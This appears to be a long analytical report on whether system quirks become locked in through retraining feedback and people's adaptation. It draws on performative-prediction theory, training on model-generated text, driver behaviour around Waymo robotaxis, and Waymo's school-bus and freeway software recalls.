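The function tanh is S-shaped. Near zero its output is about equal to its input, so here each retraining roughly doubles a small lean. For larger inputs the function levels off towards −1 or +1. A model that starts at +0.1 goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and settles at about +0.96. One that starts at −0.1 settles at about −0.96 in the same way. An exactly even mix is also stable in the formal sense, because retraining returns it unchanged, but the slightest lean in either direction moves the model away from it.

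The equation is only an illustration, but it shows why a one-off correction has to cross zero to last. If the builder takes a model that has settled at +0.96 and adjusts it to +0.1, six rounds of retraining bring it back to +0.95. If the builder adjusts it slightly further, to −0.1, retraining moves it to the opposite convention.

An advantage for one format may not be enough to make the model switch to it either. Suppose the month-first order is somewhat clearer to readers, which adds a constant to the equation: f(t+1) = tanh(2f(t) + s). With s = 0.3, a model that starts at −0.9 stays near −0.91. The day-first state disappears only when s exceeds about 0.53. In Hardt's recursion, by contrast, any signal above zero eventually determines the ranking if the multiplier is below 1. That result depends on the new model being a straight-line function of the old one. Hardt shows that the relationship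 can stay a straight line even when people's responses follow a curve, if the builder uses a matching loss, so a curved response does not by itself create several resting points.

### Surroundings with memory

In the basic framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first they had ever seen. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory. In their version, the data in each round depend on both the new model and the previous data:

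d′ = Tr(d; θ)

Here d is the old distribution of the data, d′ is the new one, and Tr is a fixed rule that turns d into d′. In one example, a fixed fraction of the population adapts to the latest model in each round.

Memory of this kind slows the fading. In the video platform example with feedback of 0.5 and no penalty, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.95 if only a tenth of the audience's behaviour adjusts to the latest model in each round. The nine tenths that carry on as before contribute 0.9, and the tenth that adjusts contributes 0.1 × 0.5. If the model and the viewing data both start with an excess of 10 minutes, 7.7 minutes remain after five rounds, and it takes 68 rounds to get down to 0.31 minutes.

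Memory can also prevent retraining from settling at all. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ is the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each change in the outcome is 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% a round, whereas without the memory term εd they would shrink by 40%. The general condition for convergence is therefore stricter than in the 2020 theorem. It requires ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1, where β and γ mean the same as in that theorem.

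Brown and colleagues prove that when that condition holds, the model and the data settle at the same point wherever they start. So memory alone delays a correction but doesn't block it. A quirk can become permanent only if the surroundings can settle into more than one state under the same model, as they can with gene symbols. If Excel stopped converting text to dates, geneticists would go on writing SEPTIN1, whereas geneticists who had never met the problem would still be writing SEPT2 and its relatives. The condition rules out such surroundings because it implies that long use of one model always leads to the same data, whatever came before.

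A builder may not notice that the population is still adjusting to earlier models. Brown and colleagues simulated a population of three groups that responded to new models at different speeds. Except where responses were very strong, accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing.

### Mistakes that leave no trace in the data

A quirk can survive retraining even when nobody responds to the model. Many systems learn outcomes only for the cases they accept. An employer finds out how well the people it hired do the job, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far wrong retraining on such data can go.

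In one worked example, every applicant would succeed if accepted. Nine in ten belong to a common type and the rest to a rare type. The model has a single parameter, which ranges from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model treats the two types alike, which is the best setting on the full data. At any positive value, it rejects everyone of the common type, so the builder sees only successful applicants of the rare type. Retraining on them pushes the parameter to its maximum, as far from the best setting as the range allows.

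If the first model had started at exactly zero, it would have accepted everyone, and retraining would have kept it there. The outcome depends on the starting point, as it did with the date formats. But here the quirk persists because the builder lacks information, which they might get fairly easily by accepting a few applicants at random. Nobody has adapted to anything, so this is not lock-in by the surroundings.

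Valdrighi and colleagues propose a different remedy, which assumes the worst about rejected cases within a range of plausible outcomes. In a simulated lending test, it came closer than the rival methods to the model that complete data would have produced. But to narrow the range, the builder has to know how sharply outcomes can differ between similar applicants, which can't be learned from accepted cases alone when the cutoff is strict.

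### When no single model is easy to find

When feedback is too strong for plain retraining, there is probably no other fast procedure that finds a stable model in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of feedback by the ratio εβ/γ from the 2020 theorem. It shows that once this ratio is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. Computer scientists call this class of problems PPAD and do not expect to find a fast method for it.

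A second result in the same paper does not rely on that expectation. Any method that learns about the world only through rounds of retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The comparison with Nash equilibria holds even for squared error and straight-line responses. Finding the resting point is easy in Hardt's similar setting because predictions there can take any value, so the resting point is the solution to a set of linear equations. The models of Anagnostides and colleagues have to stay within fixed bounds, which makes the problem hard. Both hardness results concern worst cases, and neither shows that a typical recommendation system is one.

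Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by having the builder choose at random among several models. The models come from any learning procedure with *no regret*, which means that over many rounds its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the builder picks at random among all the models the procedure has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond.

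In the back road example, suppose the app retrains on all past days, not just the latest one. If its first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. No single forecast is stable, but a random choice among a long run of these forecasts is very nearly stable.

Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several firms whose models affect the same people. They also prove a version for surroundings with any kind of memory, in which the whole sequence of models is stable. Because the theorem holds for all surroundings, including those that have locked a quirk in, we can learn only a limited amount about quirks from it. Stability here means that no single model would have done better on the data people produced, and a different history might have led them to produce quite different data.

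### Training on model-generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from the output of earlier models. Let P* be the word probabilities in text that no model has influenced, P(t) those of the current model, and λ the share of the training text that the current model wrote. A new model that fits its training text exactly reproduces the mixture:

P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)

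Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from P* by λ. Suppose a model uses a word 10 extra times per thousand words. If it writes 90% of the training text (λ = 0.9), the excess falls to 5.9 after five rounds and below 1 after 22. A fairly small share of fresh text, here 10%, is enough to remove the habit eventually.

The excess still disappears eventually if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the excess remain after each round, which approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the excess never goes away, even though the builder adds fresh text in every round.

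With no fresh text at all, the equation gives a model that never changes, so the favourite word stays exactly as frequent as it was. In studies that Hardt cites, however, repeated training on generated text made models degenerate. The results differ largely because the equation assumes an exact fit to unlimited data. In a limited sample, some rare words don't appear, and the next model may lose them.

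Builders also tend to keep their old data, which greatly slows the decline of the excess. Suppose the initial collection is the same size as each later batch, and every batch contains one part fresh text to nine parts generated text. The original excess of 10 falls to 8.6 after five rounds and 6.6 after a hundred. If the builder discarded the old text each time, practically nothing would remain after a hundred rounds. Keeping the old text slows the decline because that text already contains the favourite word, and each new addition of fresh text is a smaller share of the growing collection. In the long run, halving the excess takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the builder has already completed.

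### How real deployments may differ

Hardt's results depend on a signal that the model does not influence, and people may contaminate that signal by adapting to the model. Suppose human writers pick up half of the excess in a word the model overuses. With 90% generated text and the old data discarded, each retraining then leaves 95% of the excess instead of 90%, so the habit takes about twice as long to fade. If writers pick up all of the excess, it does not fade. For a pure convention, such as the order of day and month, there may be no independent signal to recover.

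Every kind of case also has to keep appearing in the data. An employer's rejections break this assumption. Users would also break it if they stopped asking a chatbot for something it does badly, and retraining could not then correct that fault.

A builder could in principle measure the feedback from three successive models, because in Hardt's recursion each change in a prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. If the prediction for a video goes from 20 to 16 to 14 with no penalty, the changes are −4 and −2, so the feedback is 0.5 and the prediction will settle at 12. But if viewers' tastes shift between rounds, the same calculation gives a wrong answer, and the builder can't detect the error from the three predictions alone.

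The loss in all of these models also leaves out the work of readjusting, such as a customer rewriting code. Suppose the company retrains its chatty language model with feedback of 0.5, and nothing else in the data favours the opening pleasantries. The share of answers that begin with them halves in each round, so by Hardt's measure the quirk is fading quickly. But customers' programs that delete the first line break when only some answers open with pleasantries, and nobody at the company decided to make this partial correction.

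## Do drivers and pedestrians treat self-driving cars differently?

The mathematics of retraining starts from the assumption that people respond to a deployed system. Researchers can observe this fairly directly with self-driving cars, because other road users meet them in public and can usually recognise them. Much of the research is about the cars' caution. If a car always gives way, other people may learn to go first.

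### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver who reach a crosswalk at the same time both want to go first, but they also want to avoid a collision, which would hurt the pedestrian far more. This table illustrates these preferences with made-up numbers.

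| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | pedestrian −1,000, car −100 | pedestrian 0, car −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian −1, car 0 | pedestrian −1, car −1 |

The game has two stable outcomes, where neither side would gain by acting differently. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Millard-Ball observes that on most streets pedestrians wait, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or inattentive. If the driver fails to stop with probability *q*, the pedestrian loses 1,000*q* on average by stepping out and 1 by waiting. Stepping out is therefore better only when *q* is below 1 in 1,000, so a driver who stops 99 times out of 100 is much too risky.

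If a self-driving car always yields, *q* is zero, so a pedestrian can step out without risk and delay the passengers a little at every encounter. Pedestrians let human drivers go first partly because some of them might not stop. A carmaker can't fully copy that advantage without building a car that sometimes hits people.

Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, which might shift dense neighbourhoods towards walking. He also predicted that self-driving cars would be slow in those places, which might put people off using them. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

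Both predictions assume that the car has room to brake and that pedestrians know it will brake. In The Register's (2016) account of the argument, people who don't know this at first will learn it by interacting with the cars. Pedestrians also have to tell self-driving cars from others, unless nearly all traffic is self-driving. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 100 and pedestrians can't tell which cars have human drivers. With the payoffs above, pedestrians gain by stepping out only when human drivers make up less than 10% of traffic. The predictions also assume that nothing else holds pedestrians back, and Millard-Ball pointed out that a city could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking.

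Much of the evidence about pedestrians is anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, for example, describes people in Phoenix beginning to learn that a robotaxi will yield even when it has the right of way, but gives no counts. Researchers have measured drivers' behaviour more closely.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

Drivers face a similar choice when they could pull into the space ahead of a self-driving car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured how much space drivers left when they cut in. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short traffic recordings from sensors on the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Each recording tracks the Waymo car and the vehicles around it, so the researchers could compare cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car with cut-ins ahead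 of human-driven vehicles in the same traffic.

They selected 25,906 recordings, each 9.1 seconds long, in which the Waymo car travelled at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds. Their program counted a cut-in when another vehicle met eight criteria:

- It moved at 2 m/s or more throughout the lane change.
- It crossed from a neighbouring lane into the target vehicle's lane.
- It was within 25 m of the target when it entered that lane.
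- It took between 0.5 and 6 seconds to change lanes.
- It ended up ahead of the target.
- Its sideways speed reached at least 0.3 m/s.
- It was not a parked vehicle.
- It finished within 1.5 m of the centre of the target's lane.

The gap is the distance between the rear of the vehicle cutting in and the front of the target, at the moment of entry.

| | Before the Waymo car | Before human-driven vehicles |
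|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at matched speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Each recording contains one Waymo car and often many other vehicles, and the program counted cut-ins in front of any of them within 75 m. The first row therefore does not show that drivers prefer to cut in on other humans.

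The cut-ins in front of the Waymo car happened in faster traffic than those in front of human-driven vehicles, so the comparison needs to be matched for speed. For targets travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, there were 291 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 1,007 in front of human-driven vehicles. Matching reduces the difference in median gaps only from 1.99 m to 1.74 m.

Drivers typically left less room in front of the Waymo car. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they expect to give way, while others may have unconsciously come to see its smooth braking as safer.

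Neither explanation fits the shortest gaps very well. There were fewer gaps under 5 m ahead of the Waymo car, though one might expect more if drivers felt free to squeeze in. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking stops such gaps from lasting. They also acknowledge that the Waymo car tends to follow at a longer distance, so the spaces available to other drivers may differ from the start.

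The speeds can also be interpreted in more than one way. The vehicle cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven target. Alhuraish and colleagues treat this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to accommodate them. But a faster vehicle already in front is pulling away, and a difference of 6.9 km/h widens the gap by nearly 2 m each second. In 91.4% of the cut-ins before the Waymo car, the two vehicles were not getting closer at the moment of entry. Short gaps aren't always harmless, though. In the one case the researchers replay in detail, the driver braked after entering the lane and the gap shrank from 7.6 m to 5 m.

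The detector may also be unreliable. Half of the lane changes took 0.6 seconds or less from entry until the vehicle settled in its new lane, which is very quick.

### Who was driving the Waymo car?

The study appeared in May 2026, but it uses traffic recorded in 2021 or earlier. The dataset has contained the same driving episodes since its release in 2021, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's engineers also chose episodes they considered interesting, so the recordings are not a random sample of traffic. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how they searched a far larger collection for lane changes, close encounters and hard acceleration.

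A more serious problem is that a human was driving the Waymo car in some of the recordings. Waymo describes the data in its *FAQ* as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, and warns researchers not to use it to draw conclusions about how any real vehicle behaves. Even when the software was driving, someone was probably sitting behind the wheel. The recordings come from six cities, but Waymo's cars travelled only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and had not yet begun driverless travel in San Francisco or Los Angeles, according to company figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

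The result still has some value, because another driver could have reacted to the car's appearance whoever was in control. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their branding and protruding sensors, as *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) notes. But the result can't show that drivers learned from the software's behaviour. To show that, researchers would need to compare the same streets before and after drivers became used to the cars, and the study covers only one period.

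Robotaxis have also changed since then. In January 2023, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter and found shorter following distances and harder braking than in the Waymo recordings. Their sample had only 38 car-following episodes and 13 lane changes, and they could not separate the effect of newer software from differences in roads and in how the two teams processed their data.

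Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars keep an extra buffer of at least 2 m where another vehicle might cut in. If drivers take short gaps because the cars accommodate them, a larger buffer could encourage more cutting in. The researchers also raise the possibility of making the cars slightly less predictable, to discourage drivers from exploiting them.

### Experiments with drivers

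Field experiments can control who is driving, but their samples are small. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in the Netherlands in which 18 people drove their own cars near a test vehicle. A human always drove the test vehicle, but the researchers sometimes made it look automated. When it looked automated, participants accepted smaller gaps and merged closer in front of it after overtaking.

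The researchers had also given participants positive or negative information about how automated vehicles behave, which seems to matter a great deal. *In the driver's mind* (2024) compares earlier experiments and finds shorter gaps in the two where participants received such information, but no significant difference in three where they did not. Its own experiment, on overtaking with an oncoming car approaching, gave participants no such information and also found no difference.

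That pattern supports one of Millard-Ball's assumptions, that people must know the car will yield before they take advantage of it. It is weaker evidence of what happens when people can learn this from experience, because participants in a short experiment have little chance to do so, unlike someone who drives among robotaxis every day.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several other experiments. In one, drivers followed an automated car differently only when they could recognise it. In another, with nine drivers, following an automated car made traffic steadier and lowered the risk of a crash, so not every adaptation is exploitation. In a simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their driving, but in different ways.

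Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo dataset. They sorted the vehicles into a cooperative group and a more aggressive one, using features such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the vehicle crossed the line. Waymo cars fell into the cooperative group more often than human-driven vehicles did, both when they changed lanes and when someone moved in ahead of them.

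The researchers then estimated the payoffs and looked for social dilemmas, situations where cooperation is safer overall but lets others take advantage. The vehicle changing lanes faced one in about 4% of lane changes, and the vehicle behind it in 11%. Few of these dilemmas had the structure of the game of chicken. When the researchers simulated repeated encounters, drivers became more cooperative over time, whatever the share of automated vehicles. This is some evidence that exploitation won't become widespread, though it comes from a simulation. The study uses the same data as the cut-in study, so the two are not independent, and Chung and colleagues present theirs mainly as a demonstration of method because the dataset has inaccuracies.

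### Waymo's more assertive cars

In 2025 Waymo made its cars less deferential. Bindley (2025) recalls in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo car used to wait when it reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, and reliably let people in. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt busy traffic.

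His colleague David Margines had given further reasons for the change earlier that year. According to SFist (2025), Waymo wanted to get passengers to their destinations faster. Margines also argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers, and said that Waymo's own data showed the change had made the cars safer.

This at least partly corrected a quirk, since driving doesn't require a car to let everyone else go first. But some of the old caution was obedience to the law. SFist notes that one new habit, starting to roll when a pedestrian has almost cleared the crosswalk, is technically against the rules. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents but said road rules can conflict. A car stuck behind a delivery truck, for instance, must either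 cross a double yellow line or block traffic.

People who shared the road with the cars noticed the difference:

- Marc Schreiber was crossing in front of a Waymo car when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed it. He was "taken off guard", and guessed that the company had changed the programming.
- Sophia Yen watched two Waymo cars change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so, and compared the driving to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver.
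- Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, used to avoid Waymo cars for trips downtown after one got stuck behind a double-parked vehicle for several minutes. She now takes them there without hesitation.
- Cossette Drossler doesn't want to sit behind a car that stops fully on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the software to judge the risk either.

These accounts describe surprise and, in Jeffries's case, a changed habit, but none measures whether drivers now leave more room or pedestrians wait more often. A useful test would compare either one at the same places before and after the cars' driving changed. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Some of those people may have expected the cars' older, more patient behaviour, but close calls have many possible causes.

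The crosswalk game suggests that pedestrians would be harmed by such a mistake. Suppose the car used to yield every time and now fails to yield 1 time in 100. A pedestrian who hasn't noticed keeps stepping out and loses 10 on average, compared with 1 for waiting. These numbers exaggerate the danger, since a car that goes first more often may still brake for someone in its path. But pedestrians aren't told about software updates, and the car can look the same afterwards.

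### Crashes from behind

Teoh and colleagues, writing for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers' cars in the same areas. One might expect a very cautious car to be hit from behind more often, because the drivers following it don't expect it to stop.

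That figure comes from 13 crashes in about 50 million miles, where about 22 would be expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the data are barely compatible with no difference. The researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would report to the police, which leaves out many light bumps.

Teoh and colleagues found a clearer difference in crashes where the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead. Waymo cars had only two such crashes, and their rate was 91% below that of human drivers. If people were cutting in more closely, the Waymo car seldom hit them as a result. But the comparison excludes freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not operate at the time, and many of the cut-ins in the Waymo recordings happened at highway speeds.

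The crash data run from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo changed its cars' driving style, so they can't show whether drivers have readjusted since. They also don't show that drivers behind a Waymo car had learned to expect its caution. Drivers may instead have kept their distance from a car they recognised, or the car may have braked more gently than people do.

### Was the caution locked in?

The recordings and the Dutch experiment together provide fairly good evidence of adaptation, since they have different weaknesses but both support it. Drivers who have been told nothing about the cars, however, may not change their behavior at all. The first two of the four conditions for lock-in therefore hold, though some of the caution was required by law.

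There is no comparable evidence that the adaptation is hard to undo. Drivers choose a new gap at each lane change and own no equipment that depends on the choice. Relearning might take only a few encounters, though a pedestrian could get hurt during one of them.

The fourth condition fails more clearly, because Waymo made the correction. It can alter its cars without taking them off the road. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall that it handled this way, with a software update. Other people's habits may even have encouraged the correction, since cars that always give way lose time whenever someone takes advantage of them. Bindley likens Waymo to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but neither Ludwick nor Margines gave that as a reason for the change.

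Waymo kept its cars very cautious for years, and fear of a serious crash seems a likelier reason than other road users' habits. Teoh and colleagues note that crashes involving pedestrians were enough to shut down the programmes of two other companies, Uber after a crash with a test car in 2018 and Waymo's rival Cruise after a crash with one of its robotaxis.

Making self-driving cars more assertive would be harder in the city Millard-Ball imagined, where almost every car yields and children play basketball in residential streets. People there would have good reason to rely on the cars yielding, so a company that changed this behaviour would endanger them and might decide to leave its cars as they were.

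## Have roads, rules and public services been changed for self-driving cars?

American authorities have begun to adjust road markings, regulations and the routines of public services for self-driving cars. These take longer to change than drivers' habits, so lock-in is more likely there. A driver who has learned to leave a smaller gap in front of a Waymo car can go back to a larger one the next day. Most of the adjustments would suit any self-driving car, and the few that respond to a particular fault in Waymo's cars have not made that fault harder to correct.

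### Lines that cameras can find

American road agencies follow a national manual on signs, signals and markings, which each state can amend. The 2023 edition has a part on automated vehicles, the official term for self-driving cars, and California adopted its own version in January 2026. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), a chapter of that version from the state's transport department, lists changes that agencies "should consider" if they want to accommodate these vehicles better:

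- *Wider lines.* Ordinary lane lines and edge lines should be at least 6 inches (15 cm) wide.
- *Dotted lines past ramps.* At an exit, the solid line at the edge of the road bends away along the ramp. A dotted line across the opening gives a car that steers by the edge line something to follow.
- *Paint as well as raised markers.* Some roads mark lanes with small studs fixed to the surface. Agencies should use these only as a supplement to painted lines.
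- *LED refresh rates.* LED signals flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a very short exposure can catch the light while it is off and record a dark signal. Caltrans asks agencies to consider the refresh rate, without naming a figure.

Caltrans advises agencies to remove outdated markings at roadworks as soon as they can, because software can mistake the remains of an old line for a current one and put the car in the wrong position.

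All of these measures are optional, and Caltrans expects they may also help human drivers. The chapter's one strict requirement is that an agency may add a machine-readable code to a sign only if people can't see the code and the sign stays just as legible to them.

Any system that steers by camera has to find the lane, so trouble with faint lines is a limitation of machine vision in general rather than a quirk of one company's cars. The guidance is weak evidence that roads have changed, because agencies are free to ignore it.

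Wider lines would also be fairly easy to undo. Traffic wears the paint away, so the agency has to repaint the lines anyway. If cars stopped needing the extra width, the agency could paint narrower lines next time and save money, since a 6-inch line takes 50% more paint than a 4-inch one.

### Separate lanes and roadside transmitters

Reserving a lane for automated vehicles is a much bigger change. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* that several countries are discussing such lanes. Their experiment tested how human drivers in the neighbouring lanes would respond.

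The researchers put 63 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and assigned each to one of four motorway layouts. Three layouts had a reserved lane near the ramps, 1,200, 1,500 or 1,800 m long, and the fourth had none. Each driver made four trips of about eight minutes. The researchers varied the chance that a newly generated vehicle was an automated truck from 20% to 80% between trips.

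The layout had no detectable effect on safety margins, near-collisions from behind or workload. Travel times differed by at most five seconds per 1.5 km section. Each layout had only 15 to 17 drivers, mostly in their twenties or younger, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on safety.

As the trucks' share rose from 20% to 80%, the time drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of their following time. Chen and colleagues found that drivers had not changed how they followed either trucks or other vehicles. They kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout, and they now spent more of their following time behind trucks (48%, up from 8%). The figures would come out this way if, for example, drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds about 31% of the time behind other vehicles and 5% of the time behind trucks, whatever the traffic.

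The same problem could affect any study that compares traffic before and after self-driving cars arrive, because average behaviour can change without anyone learning anything.

A reserved lane would serve automated vehicles in general. If it is an existing lane marked off with paint and signs, the authority can return it to ordinary traffic with little building work, though haulage firms that had bought trucks to use it might object.

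Roadside transmitters could cause more lock-in. Caltrans describes them as a backup for a car's own sensors that can alert cars to roadworks or an approaching train. The transmitters are of little use until cars carry matching receivers, and vice versa. Farrell and Saloner's two firms faced the same difficulty when each waited for the other to adopt a new standard. An early choice of radio standard might therefore stay in use despite better alternatives, but that would lock in a way of communicating rather than a quirk in how a car drives.

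### Fire crews and police

A firefighter can wave a human driver away from a burning building, but a robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel to wave at. California responded with rules for every manufacturer, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

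Under these rules, local emergency officials can declare an electronic exclusion zone. The companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out until the incident is over. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, give them a way to take manual control of a car, and update their first-responder plans every year. The rules also set new training requirements. Some provisions applied immediately, and others take effect in stages.

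The companies do most of the work. Emergency services have to learn how to issue the orders and handle the cars, but they could easily drop these routines if the cars could respond to a firefighter's gestures. The routines address the general problem of cars having no driver.

It isn't yet clear how well the rules work. In June 2026, Maxwell reported that CNN had found emergency responders were still struggling with problems the cars caused.

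### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, at least on a two-lane road with no median. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but set off again too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

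Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused a fault only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the school bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle. The car moved off to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

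Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and the update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo owned every car, so it had no customers to contact and no repairs to arrange. It counted 12 citations and no collisions from the fault.

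The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more violations in November that it said came after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying the update was sufficient and its cars now handled school buses better than people do.

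Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. In one case, on 19 December, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to the bus. The district repeated its request.

Waymo may be right that people are worse at stopping for school buses. A national association of school transport directors estimates that drivers pass them illegally 42 million times a year. But that total doesn't show how often human drivers fail to stop per bus encountered, and even if Waymo's cars did better than people, that would not show that the update had worked.

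The fault described in the filing may also have been only one of several. Atlanta's school district recorded nine violations in a period that began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

A fix is also hard to check when failures are rare. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks. If the update had only halved the failure rate, and citations came at random, Waymo would still have had nearly a one in five chance of seeing none for two weeks. The company can install new software on thousands of cars in that time, but it needs longer to learn from their driving whether the software works.

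Since November 2026, NHTSA has been examining whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, has opened its own case on the Austin incidents.

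Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can't cite violations that nobody reports.

By the test for telling the two kinds of obstacle apart, the obstacle to this correction was inside the system, not in other people's habits. If Waymo could have instantly made its cars wait properly, children, bus drivers and the company would all have been better off immediately.

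Atlanta's school district adapted to Waymo specifically, by urging bus drivers to take extra care when they saw one of its cars near a stop. This takes little effort, and drivers can stop doing it once the cars are fixed. But it could delay the fix by hiding the fault. A bus driver who lets a Waymo car pass before putting out the stop arm prevents a violation, but also gives the company one less example to learn from. An employer has a similar problem when it never finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

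### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has had to suspend them twice since. Many in the industry had expected freeways to be easier than city streets because freeways have no jaywalkers, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

The first suspension followed a series of errors at roadworks, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also prioritised a sensible aim at the wrong moment.

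Waymo took its cars off freeways, started installing a software update on 16 June and began returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, three days before the last three incidents.

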